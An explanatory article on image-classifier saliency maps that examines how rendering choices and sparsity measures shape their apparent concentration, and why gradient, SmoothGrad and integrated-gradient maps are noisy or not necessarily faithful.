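# Concentrated and scattered saliency maps, and whether sparser explanations are more faithful

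## What do "concentrated", "scattered" and "faithful" mean for a saliency map?

A saliency map is an image, the same size as the picture given to a classifier, in which brighter pixels mark the places that mattered more to the classifier's output, according to some method. The number behind each pixel's brightness is its attribution. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a number, called the class score, for each category it covers, such as "gazelle" or "church". Its answer is the category with the highest score. Researchers use saliency maps because the scores come from millions of multiplications, and nobody can read the reason for an answer directly from those.

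Some of these maps highlight one small patch, such as the gazelle's head, while others have bright dots scattered over the animal, the grass and the sky. Concentrated maps are easier to read than scattered ones, and many papers count that as an advantage. Whether they also describe the classifier better is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because the same attributions can look concentrated or scattered depending on how they are drawn.

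### The simple gradient

The most basic saliency map is the simple gradient. It consists of the derivatives of the class score with respect to each colour value of each pixel, with no further processing. If raising one pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the gazelle score by 0.03, the derivative for that pixel is about 3. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents saliency maps this way and adds that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

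Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They started from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function (the first-order Taylor expansion) approximates it near any one image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network gives all of them, so the map takes very little computation.

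A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, which may differ from the effect of deleting the pixel. The map also depends on which output is used in the calculation. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score instead of the probability that classifiers usually report, because a fall in the score for "church" can by itself raise the probability of "gazelle". They gave this reason for a companion technique, which generates an image with a high class score, but it also applies to saliency maps.

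### From numbers to a picture

A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, each of which may be positive or negative, but the map needs a single brightness for the pixel. If the derivatives are +2, −1 and −1, their sum is 0, which makes the pixel black. The sum of their absolute values is 4. Simonyan and colleagues used only the largest absolute value, which is 2. All three methods are defensible, but the first can make pixels black that the other two show as bright.

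*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason for dropping the signs. A dark ball on a bright background may produce negative derivatives where a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, so in photographs the sign is a poor guide to whether a pixel matters. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows its maps both ways, once as absolute values and once with different colours for positive and negative scores.

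The brightness scale, applied next, can completely change how concentrated a map looks. Gradient maps usually contain a few pixels with values far above the rest. Suppose every pixel in a 224 by 224 image (50,176 pixels) has attribution 1, except for one that has 100. If 0 is shown as black and the highest value as white, the ordinary pixels get a grey level of about 3 out of 255. The map then shows one white dot on black, which is about as concentrated as a map can look, although the dot holds only 0.2 per cent of the total attribution. If all values are capped at the 99th percentile before scaling, which is 1 here, the whole image is white.

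Smilkov and colleagues recommend that cap because without it a map may come out almost entirely black. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also warns that an unclipped map can come close to showing a single pixel. The usual procedure, described in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019), is to take absolute values, sum them over the three colour channels, cap the result at the 99th percentile and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The cap makes maps legible by making them look more scattered.

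A map's appearance also depends on the value used to scale it. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) shows one explanation divided by four different values: its own maximum, its own 99th percentile, and the maximum and 99th percentile over a whole set of explanations. If each map is divided by its own maximum, the strongest pixel in a weak map gets the same shade as the strongest pixel in a strong one.

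How concentrated a map looks also depends on how it is coloured. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) shows the same kind of saliency values as a two-tone mask, contour lines or a heatmap. For the heatmap, the designer picks a lower and an upper limit, and everything under the lower limit takes the bottom colour, so raising that limit can remove a haze over the background. The popular "jet" colour scale runs from red through green to blue, so unimportant pixels turn blue instead of vanishing. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) gives this as a disadvantage, because those regions stay visible and can draw the eye. Its experiments therefore included a second rendering of the same map, which blurred the unimportant parts of the photograph.

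Some methods also multiply each derivative by the pixel's own value, which makes the map look crisper. Smilkov and colleagues noted that this crispness may come from the photograph, because a sharp edge in the picture can produce a sharp edge in the map even where the derivatives have none. If black is represented as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations* argues against this multiplication for images because it artificially enhances the map.

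Blurring and thresholding change a saliency map's values as well as its appearance. Blurring tends to join neighbouring dots into patches. A cut-off at the 95th percentile sets 95% of pixels to zero, whichever method produced the map. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), a study of explanations for brain scans, took absolute values, smoothed each map with a Gaussian blur 4 mm wide at half its height, scaled it to its 99th percentile and then tried several cut-offs, from none up to the 99th percentile. Higher cut-offs gave maps too sparse to interpret by eye.

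### Sparsity and the Gini index

Since looks depend so heavily on drawing, researchers measure concentration on the attributions themselves. Sparsity is the degree to which a few pixels hold most of the total absolute attribution, wherever they lie. The usual measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Take the absolute attributions of N pixels and sort them upwards, from v₁ to v_N. Then

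G = 1 − 2 Σ (vₖ / Σv) · ((N − k + ½) / N)

The first factor is the pixel's share of the total. The second is a weight that falls from almost 1 for the smallest pixel to almost 0 for the largest. When the small pixels together hold a good part of the total, the sum is large and G is low. (*H-Sets* (2026), which uses this formula to compare attribution methods, describes the larger elements as getting the higher weights. The arithmetic runs the other way.)

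In a ten-pixel image, the weights are 0.95, 0.85 and so on down to 0.05, and they add up to 5. If all ten pixels score equally, each has a share of 0.1, the sum is 0.5 and G is 0. If two pixels split the total score equally, their shares of 0.5 are multiplied by the weights 0.15 and 0.05, the sum is 0.1 and G is 0.8. If one pixel has the whole score, the sum is 0.05 and G is 0.9. When m pixels out of N share the whole score equally, G is 1 − m/N, so the index gets close to 1 only in large images.

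When reading published values, it helps to know that any map in which a fraction f of the pixels is exactly zero has a Gini index of at least f. The brain-scan cut-off at the 95th percentile alone therefore guarantees an index of at least 0.95. Even random noise, made by taking the absolute value of one number per pixel from a bell curve centred on zero, has an index of about 0.41, compared with 0.002 for the map with the single white dot.

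### Sparsity is blind to position

The Gini index does not depend on where pixels lie, so the value for two pixels out of ten is 0.8 whether the two touch or sit in opposite corners. Compactness, or how much the highly scored pixels adjoin one another, is a different property that the Gini index cannot measure. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) make it a basic requirement that reordering the values leaves the sparsity unchanged, and all fifteen measures they compare meet it.

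In a photograph-sized image, a scattered map can have a much higher Gini index than a map most people would call concentrated. If a random tenth of the pixels share all the attribution equally, the map is speckled from edge to edge and its Gini index is 0.9. If the pixels in a solid square covering a quarter of the image share all the attribution equally, the index is 0.75.

Averaging neighbouring pixels before computing the index can make it sensitive to position. If the ten pixels form two rows of five, averaging each column leaves five values. The index then stays at 0.8 when the two bright pixels are in the same column, but drops to 0.6 when they are in opposite corners. The method is imperfect because the index also drops to 0.6 when they are side by side. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) applies such averaging at several scales, using both the Gini index and entropy, to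 compare CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, with adversarially trained versions of it (trained on inputs altered, within a small bound, to raise the model's loss). Averaging changed the attributions of the adversarially trained versions more than those of ordinary CLIP, a difference in arrangement that a single pixel-level figure could not have isolated.

### Other measures, and where they part

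There are several alternatives to the Gini index. Hoyer sparsity, (√N − Σv/√Σv²) / (√N − 1), compares the sum of the N pixel values with the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 0 when all pixels are equal and 1 when one pixel holds the whole total. Entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each pixel's share of the total, is highest for an even map and zero when one pixel holds everything. A cruder measure is the share of pixels below some threshold. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) uses the maximum-to-mean ratio, computed after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1.

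Here are all of them for five maps of ten pixels. The thresholds are fractions of the total attribution.

| Distribution of the attribution | Gini | Hoyer | Entropy (bits) | Share below 1% | Share below 10% | Maximum-to-mean, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten equal | 0 | 0 | 3.32 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| One holds half, nine split the rest | 0.40 | 0.58 | 2.58 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Five split everything | 0.50 | 0.43 | 2.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
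| Two split everything | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 |
| One holds everything | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |

The measures agree at the extremes but disagree about the second and third rows, which are a bright peak over a faint haze and a moderate group on a clean background. Gini and entropy rank the group as more concentrated than the peak, while Hoyer and the maximum-to-mean ratio do the reverse. The threshold count can give either ranking, depending on the threshold. The ratio in the last column is computed after stretching, which subtracts the haze, so a map with half its attribution in the background scores the same 10 as a map with none there.

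To find the best measure of sparsity, Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen against six criteria. Moving value from a large entry to a smaller one should lower the sparsity. Multiplying every entry by a constant should leave it unchanged, and adding a constant to every entry should lower it. Duplicating the whole list should leave it unchanged. Making one entry extremely large should raise it, and so should appending zeros. Only the Gini index met all six criteria. The Hoyer measure failed only the duplication test, which they conceded is arguable and makes no difference when the number of values is fixed.

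The number of pixels in a saliency map is often not fixed. Some methods compute a coarse grid and enlarge it to the size of the photograph, which can be done by duplicating pixels. A map with two bright pixels out of ten has a Hoyer sparsity of 0.81. Copying every pixel once, so that four in twenty are bright, lowers it to 0.71 but leaves the Gini index at 0.8. For a full image of 224 by 224 pixels with a fifth of them bright, Hoyer sparsity is about 0.56. The result of comparing methods at different resolutions could therefore depend entirely on which measure is used.

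Papers also use similar names for different measures, and a higher score does not always mean a sparser map. *xai_evals* (2025), a software toolkit, defines "sparseness" as the share of attributions that are exactly zero, so higher means sparser. A tiny non-zero value counts as much as a huge one, so a map with slight noise everywhere scores 0. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which scores words rather than pixels, defines "sparsity" as the share of scores with an absolute value of at least 0.1. Lower therefore means sparser, but zero is bad because it means no word got a notable score. The paper also computes the Gini index, for which higher means sparser.

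Concentration measures also disagree on real maps. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares six attribution methods on six networks using the Gini index, two kinds of entropy and JPEG compressibility, which is how small the map becomes as a compressed image file. One method, IDGI, scored well on the Gini index because it put its attribution into a few isolated, extremely high values, although the background was still noisy. The paper's own method produced no such extreme values, but scored well on entropy and compressibility because its background was less noisy. The paper also acknowledges that a map concentrated on the object and a map concentrated on a few noise pixels can have similar concentration statistics.

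A map's sparsity can even change while its ranking of the pixels stays the same. Ten pixels with the values 1 to 10 have a Gini index of 0.3. Cubing the values raises the index to 0.57 without changing their order. Gomez and colleagues did something similar to a real map of a bird photograph, multiplying its scores by a coefficient and then applying a softmax, a function that exaggerates differences. With larger coefficients, the highlighted area shrank from a broad region to a small spot. Faithfulness tests that use only the order of the pixels gave every version the same result.

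### When the numbers contradict a method's reputation

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often black, to the actual image, then multiplies the average by the change in each pixel. Its maps can be sparser than simple gradient maps by the Gini index, although people often call them scattered. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, computed both kinds of map for a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, which they had trained on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. They also pruned the network, deleting up to 70 per cent of its weights. The IG maps had the higher Gini index at every level of pruning, including none, and looked less noisy to the researchers.

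The multiplication probably explains part of this. With a black baseline, a dark pixel changes little along the path, so its attribution is close to zero however large its gradients are. In a photograph with dark areas, IG therefore gives many pixels near-zero attribution, which the Gini index counts as sparsity, even though the remaining attribution can still be spread across the image. The ranking comes from one network on ten classes and may not hold for other models, but it is enough to show that "IG is scattered" describes how the maps look or how compact they are, and does not follow from the usual sparsity figure.

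An older comparison points the same way, though it did not include the simple gradient. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) reported Gini indices on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). What the paper calls the gradient family, here IG and expected gradients (a variant of IG that averages over many baselines), was far sparser than two other methods. IG and expected gradients scored between 0.52 and 0.92. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer, scored between 0.05 and 0.17. Occlusion, which replaces one pixel at a time and records the change in the score, scored between 0.06 and 0.33.

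The low figures are hard to believe for MNIST. Most of a digit image is black, and black was the baseline in one of the set-ups. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so occlusion and DeepLIFT must both give it an attribution of exactly zero. With roughly four-fifths of the pixels at zero, the index for both methods has to be about 0.8 or higher, but the reported values are 0.06 and 0.05. The calculation must have included something other than the formula above, perhaps a shift of signed scores into the positive range. Until someone repeats it, the gap between the families is weak evidence.

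Shih and colleagues suspected that IG with a black baseline scored high on sparsity partly because it hid features that mattered. They also described the attributions from black baselines on house numbers and CIFAR-10 as rather noisy. IG's indices on those datasets were 0.61 and 0.57, not very far above the 0.41 of pure noise.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A sparse, compact map can still be unfaithful. Faithfulness is how accurately a map shows what the model's output depends on, while plausibility is how well the map matches what a person expects the model to use. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper from research on language, illustrates the difference with a program that learns from explanations written by people and then writes its own for a model's decisions. Its explanations will sound convincing, but nothing ties them to how the model decided. The paper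 adds that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

This confusion is easy to make with images, because the natural check on a map is whether it highlights the object. Simonyan and colleagues expected high derivatives to mark the object's location, and they entered their maps in a competition for drawing boxes around objects. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which is respectable for a network that had never seen a box in training. But this error rate measures localisation. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water rather than the boat. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes the same habit in language research, where a common measure of plausibility is the overlap between a model's highlighted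 words and the words that people marked.

Human agreement is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, and the cases where the two differ can be the valuable ones. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that implausible explanations are the useful ones, presumably because an explanation that matches expectations tells the user little new. It also advises researchers not to claim faithfulness at all while the true dependence of a deep network on its inputs remains unknown. That seems too strict, since deleting pixels and rerunning the classifier gives some evidence, but the paper is right that an ordinary trained network has no known correct explanation to compare against.

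A compact map on the object looks plausible because people expect a classifier to use the object, and objects usually occupy one part of a photograph. Whether concentration also makes a map more faithful depends on the model and the image. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which deals with aerial and satellite scenes, warns that both the Gini index and entropy can rate an accurate map poorly when the evidence covers the whole image.

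Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad, which averages simple gradients over noisy copies of an image. They inspected 200 images and found its maps more coherent than those of IG or the simple gradient, meaning, for example, that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This is a judgement of plausibility, and they did not present it as more than that. They left open two explanations for the speckle in the raw maps. The seemingly random pixels may really be central to the network's decision, in which case removing them discards true information. Alternatively, the derivative at a single point may be a poor measure of importance, and much of the speckle may come from meaningless fluctuations in the derivative between nearly identical images.

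## Why do gradient methods spread attribution across the image?

Most image networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the class score is a linear function of the pixels and the simple gradient stays the same. When a change to the image switches a unit, the gradient jumps to a new value, although the score does not jump. A deep network has so many units that a change too small to see can switch many of them at once.

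Smilkov and colleagues showed how large these jumps can be. They gradually added a faint random pattern (standard deviation 0.01) to a photograph and recorded the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The first and last pictures look identical to a person, and the network classified every picture in between correctly. The pixel's red, green and blue derivatives still swung widely, even compared with the largest derivative in the map.

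### Shattered gradients

This gets worse in deeper networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied a toy network with one input, one output, 200 ReLU units in each layer and random weights. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

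The derivative of the output with respect to the input is a sum over all the paths between them that run only through units that are on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. For a typical pair of inputs, each input turns on half the units in a layer, and a quarter are on for both. Each layer therefore halves the fraction of the first input's paths that are also open for the second. After L layers, the two derivatives share a fraction 1/2^L of their paths. Because the weights are random, the correlation between the derivatives is also 1/2^L, which is 0.125 for three layers and about 0.001 for ten.

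Many modern networks are residual networks, or ResNets, which have connections that carry a layer's input forward unchanged, so some of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. Balduzzi and colleagues found that, with the usual rescaling of each layer's values, the correlation in such networks falls only as 1/√L over L layers, to about 0.1 after 100 layers.

These results do not fully explain a speckled saliency map. The theorems apply to fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The theorems also describe one derivative at many inputs, whereas a saliency map shows many derivatives at one input. Speckle appears only if the derivatives of neighbouring pixels fluctuate separately, which is a plausible but additional assumption. The work does establish that the gradient at one image can be a poor guide to the gradient at a similar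 one.

### Irrelevant features that stay switched on

Background pixels usually have some gradient, which jumps between images do not explain. A pixel's derivative is exactly zero only when no open path connects it to the class score or when the contributions of the open paths cancel exactly, and both are rare in a large network.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) hypothesize that the noise arises because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features between the image and the output. If a patch of grass activates some units in every layer, it is connected to the score through those units and so gets a gradient, whether or not the grass matters much to the decision. They complained that new methods had been built on earlier explanations of the noise before anyone had verified them, and they ran several experiments to test their own explanation.

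In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues covered the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 square of random pixels, about a tenth of the picture. They trained a network on these images, and its accuracy barely changed. The square was useless for telling classes apart, yet the simple gradient gave it clearly non-zero scores. In a later version, they used the same square in every image and measured how much attribution it received. IG and SmoothGrad also gave it non-trivial amounts, even after the weakest 95 per cent of each map was removed, while DeepLIFT gave it very little.

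The simple gradient measures whether the score would change if the square changed slightly, and it may well change. Because the square was the same in every image, training gave the network no reason to become insensitive to changes in it. The network also applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that responds to edges on a truck also responds to edges in the square. The gradient may therefore accurately measure a sensitivity that has nothing to do with the task. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful, but their experiment shows that gradient maps highlight pixels that carry no information about the class, not that the maps misdescribe the network. Kim and colleagues also cautioned that the experiment does not prove that all noise in saliency maps is irrelevant.

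The second experiment examined the network's internal activations. For 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class, they outlined the object by hand or by mask, then blanked out either the object's activations or the background's, a few at a time. They tracked the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. Blanking the object's activations reduced this lead much more. Yet the network seemed to pass on background features about as often as object features. This observation is the core of their hypothesis, but it rests on visual inspection of the activations, and they left a proper count to future work.

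They also traced gradients backwards through Inception v4, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. Near the output, the background had relatively small gradients. The backward calculation multiplies by another set of weights at each layer, and the background noise grew at each step until plain areas were bright in the saliency map. Their method, Rectified Gradient, discards weak contributions at every layer to stop this growth.

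### How much of the map depends on the random seed

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training images. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNette with different seeds. Their accuracies ranged only from 87.4 to 89.1 per cent, but their gradient maps for the same photograph differed greatly. For a picture of a golf ball, two copies picked by hand for their differences highlighted areas with almost no overlap.

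To measure this, they averaged the 30 maps of each image and computed each pixel's standard deviation across them. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the average map divided by the size of the standard deviations, with each size measured as the square root of the sum of squares. For the simple gradient on ResNet-18 it was 0.59, so the part that varied with the seed was 70 per cent larger than the part that stayed the same. In squared terms, the common part makes up 0.59² / (1 + 0.59²), or about a quarter, of a typical map. This is a slight overestimate, because 30 maps of pure noise would have a ratio of about 0.18 rather than zero.

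The table gives the ratios for two residual networks. Grad-CAM, the last method, computes a coarse grid of scores from a late layer instead of going back to the pixels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ImageNette, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| IG | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
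| Grad-CAM, late layer | 1.59 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Only Grad-CAM scored above 1. Averaging over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) helped IG on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNette, although the comparison is rough because the SmoothGrad figures come from only 50 images per dataset. So a map can look much cleaner and still depend heavily on the seed.

Woerl and colleagues then trained many small networks on pictures of clothing to find out what causes the effect. Wider layers raised the ratio and extra layers lowered it. Adding ReLUs or another nonlinear step greatly lowered it. The ReLU's sharp corner does not seem to be essential, since a VGG-19 network gave similar results with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape. Changing only the order of the training images, with the starting weights fixed, still produced visibly different maps.

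Each map could still be right about its own network, because the 30 networks differ even though they have the same accuracy. Woerl and colleagues suspected that the networks relied partly on different features of the same object, with varying background noise on top. They were mainly concerned with scientists who use a classifier to learn about the world, such as which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. These scientists want to remove the effect of the seed, and averaging the maps of 30 networks improves the ratio about 5.5 times. The average is less useful to someone who wants to know how one particular network works, because it also reflects the other 29.

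### SmoothGrad

Instead of averaging over networks, SmoothGrad averages the simple gradients of n copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise added to every pixel:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇S(x + εₖ)

Here S is the class score, ∇S is its gradient, and each εₖ is a fresh noise pattern with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ between 10 and 20 per cent of the range from the darkest to the brightest value, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. The settings have hardly changed since, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 samples and a σ of 5 to 20 per cent.

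The formula has a second reading. Define a blurred model whose score for an image is the average of S over all noisy copies of that image:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)]

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so ∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)], which SmoothGrad approaches as n grows. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the simple gradient of a blurred model. The blurring averages the score over noisy copies of the image, not the map over neighboring pixels.

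For example, the derivative of a single ReLU is 0 for an input just below zero and 1 for an input just above. If σ is 1, the blurred ReLU has a derivative of 0.46 at −0.1 and 0.54 at +0.1, so these two nearly identical inputs get nearly identical gradients.

However, the smoothed map explains a blurred version of the model rather than the model in use. With 15 per cent noise, the copies of the image are visibly grainy, and the map describes the network's average behaviour on them. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) argues more generally that smoothed explanations describe a surrogate model, and it defines an "explanation gap" to measure the resulting distortion.

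Some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies are not valid images. A black pixel is already at the bottom of the range, so half of all noise values push it below black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the effect of such samples SmoothGrad's inherent noise and measures it by the probability of leaving the valid range, which it puts at up to 12.62 per cent. This probability does not directly measure how much the map changes.

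### Why averaging leaves a haze

Even if the blurred model ignored the background entirely, a SmoothGrad map would not be black there. Suppose a background pixel has a true gradient of zero, and each sample's gradient there has independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The average of 50 samples still has a standard deviation of τ/√50, or about 0.14τ. The map displays absolute values, so positive and negative errors both appear as brightness. The mean absolute value of such noise is 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the average brightness is about 0.11τ, compared with 0.8τ for a single sample.

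Averaging 50 samples makes the haze seven times fainter, but it still covers many pixels. If a tenth of the pixels have a true gradient of τ and the rest have zero, the irrelevant pixels hold 86 per cent of the total absolute attribution in a single gradient map. After 50 samples they still hold about half. Lowering their share to 5 per cent would take almost 19,000 samples, because the noise falls only with the square root of n and never becomes exactly zero.

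Taking absolute values before averaging would leave the haze at 0.8τ, because errors cancel only when they have opposite signs. Squaring each gradient before averaging, as the variant SmoothGrad-Squared does, also prevents the errors from cancelling.

The assumption of independent noise is a simplification, and Smilkov and colleagues presented their explanation of why averaging works as a conjecture. They noticed that averaging helped most when the object stood against a plain background, and suggested that random noise may affect some textures more than others. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) later set out a theoretical framework for adding noise to reduce noise, which also covers NoiseGrad, a method that adds noise to the network's weights.

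### Integrated gradients

IG addresses a different weakness of the simple gradient, called saturation. Once a feature has had its full effect on the output, a small further change does nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. Saturation explains why important pixels can be dark. If a map is scaled to its own maximum, a dim object also makes the background look brighter.

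To get around this, IG collects gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, i is the pixel, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline, the photograph fades in from black along the path. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5 per cent of the integral's value.

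The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is the property called completeness. The proof takes three lines. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at point α of the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IG attributions, and integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The corners of the ReLUs normally don't affect these integrals, because the path crosses them only at isolated points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, showed that IG gives ReLU networks the same attributions as softplus approximations of them.

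### What the baseline hides

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gives any pixel that equals the baseline an attribution of zero. Completeness fixes the sum of all attributions, so the attributions of the remaining pixels must add up to that total.

Suppose a model measures the contrast between two pixels, F = x₂ − x₁, and in the image x₁ is black (0) and x₂ is white (1). The simple gradient has an absolute value of 1 at both pixels. IG attributes the whole contrast of 1 to x₂ with a black baseline, all of it to x₁ with a white baseline, and 0.5 to each pixel with a mid-grey baseline. All three IG maps are complete, and only the baseline differs between them. For this model, the two sparsest maps each omit a pixel on which the output depends.

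Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. They noted that an image of random noise would also qualify, but that a black image may show edges more cleanly. Researchers have not settled which baseline to use, and *Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) lists sensitivity to the baseline among the problems with integrated gradients, along with noise from irrelevant gradients.

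### How noise builds up along the path

IG averages hundreds of gradients, but this may cancel less noise than SmoothGrad's averaging does, because the steps lie along a line and nearby steps can have similar errors. If each of 300 steps had independent noise of size τ, the average would have noise of only 0.06τ. If the error stayed the same for 30 steps at a time, the average would include only ten independent errors, and its noise would be 0.32τ. IG then multiplies the average by the pixel's change from the baseline, so bright background pixels get the most noise when the baseline is black.

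In experiments, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which proposes a path that adapts to the model, found that one source of noise was stretches of the straight path where irrelevant pixels had large, correlated gradients. Taking more steps does not remove this noise, because it only brings the sum closer to the integral, which includes those stretches.

Completeness does not limit the noise either, because it restricts only the signed sum of the attributions. Suppose the output rises by 1 between baseline and image, and each pixel's attribution in a 224 by 224 image (50,176 pixels) has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The errors mostly cancel in the signed sum, shifting it by about 0.2, which the other attributions can offset. Their absolute values, however, add up to about 40. A map can therefore satisfy completeness while its background holds dozens of times more absolute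 attribution than the output change it is meant to explain.

### Why completeness does not ensure faithfulness

In *Soft Local Completeness*, Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) argue that completeness over the whole image is too weak to make a map faithful. Any map with a non-zero sum becomes complete when multiplied by the right constant. If the output rises by 0.8, a flat map that gives each of 50,176 pixels 0.000016 is complete, and so is a map that gives 0.8 to one pixel chosen at random. The first has a Gini index of 0 and the second almost 1, but neither shows which pixels the model relied on. Haddad and colleagues add that several well-regarded methods do well in tests without satisfying completeness, so it is not necessary either.

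Sensible methods can also satisfy completeness and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire path. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs from their baseline to their actual values, gives each input ½. Both attributions are complete, though IG concentrates the change on one input while Shapley-Shubik divides it evenly, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is somewhat subjective.

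Other axioms rule out some attribution methods without favouring clean backgrounds. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn set out to repair earlier claims that IG is the only method with certain properties. They show that, within a class of methods, only IG satisfies all four of completeness, linearity, a rule about symmetric inputs and the "dummy" axiom. Of these, only the dummy axiom requires zero attribution, and only for inputs on which the function does not depend. Hardly any pixel has strictly no effect on a trained image network's output.

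Haddad and colleagues propose applying completeness to parts of the image. In their example, a classifier's response to a photograph of an owl is 0.8 (the class probability minus that of a black image). Three other versions of the photograph, each with a different region blacked out, also get 0.8. If the visible pixels must add up to 0.8 in every version, and no attribution is negative, each blacked-out region must have zero attribution. All the attribution then falls on the remaining central stripe, which contains the owl. Here the concentration follows from the model's behaviour on altered pictures, and a flat map would not meet the requirement.

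Real models seldom allow an exact solution. Suppose a classifier needs only one of the owl's eyes, so its response is 0.8 whether one or both are visible. Each eye would need an attribution of 0.8, but the two attributions would also have to sum to 0.8. Haddad and colleagues therefore look for the map with the smallest errors. For each of many random masks, they compute the completeness gap, which is the model's response to the visible part minus the sum of the attributions there. They square each gap, divide it by the number of visible pixels and minimise the average. If each eye is one pixel, this gives an attribution of 0.6 per eye. The total of 1.2 exceeds the response of 0.8, so the map with the smallest average error across the masks violates completeness for the whole image.

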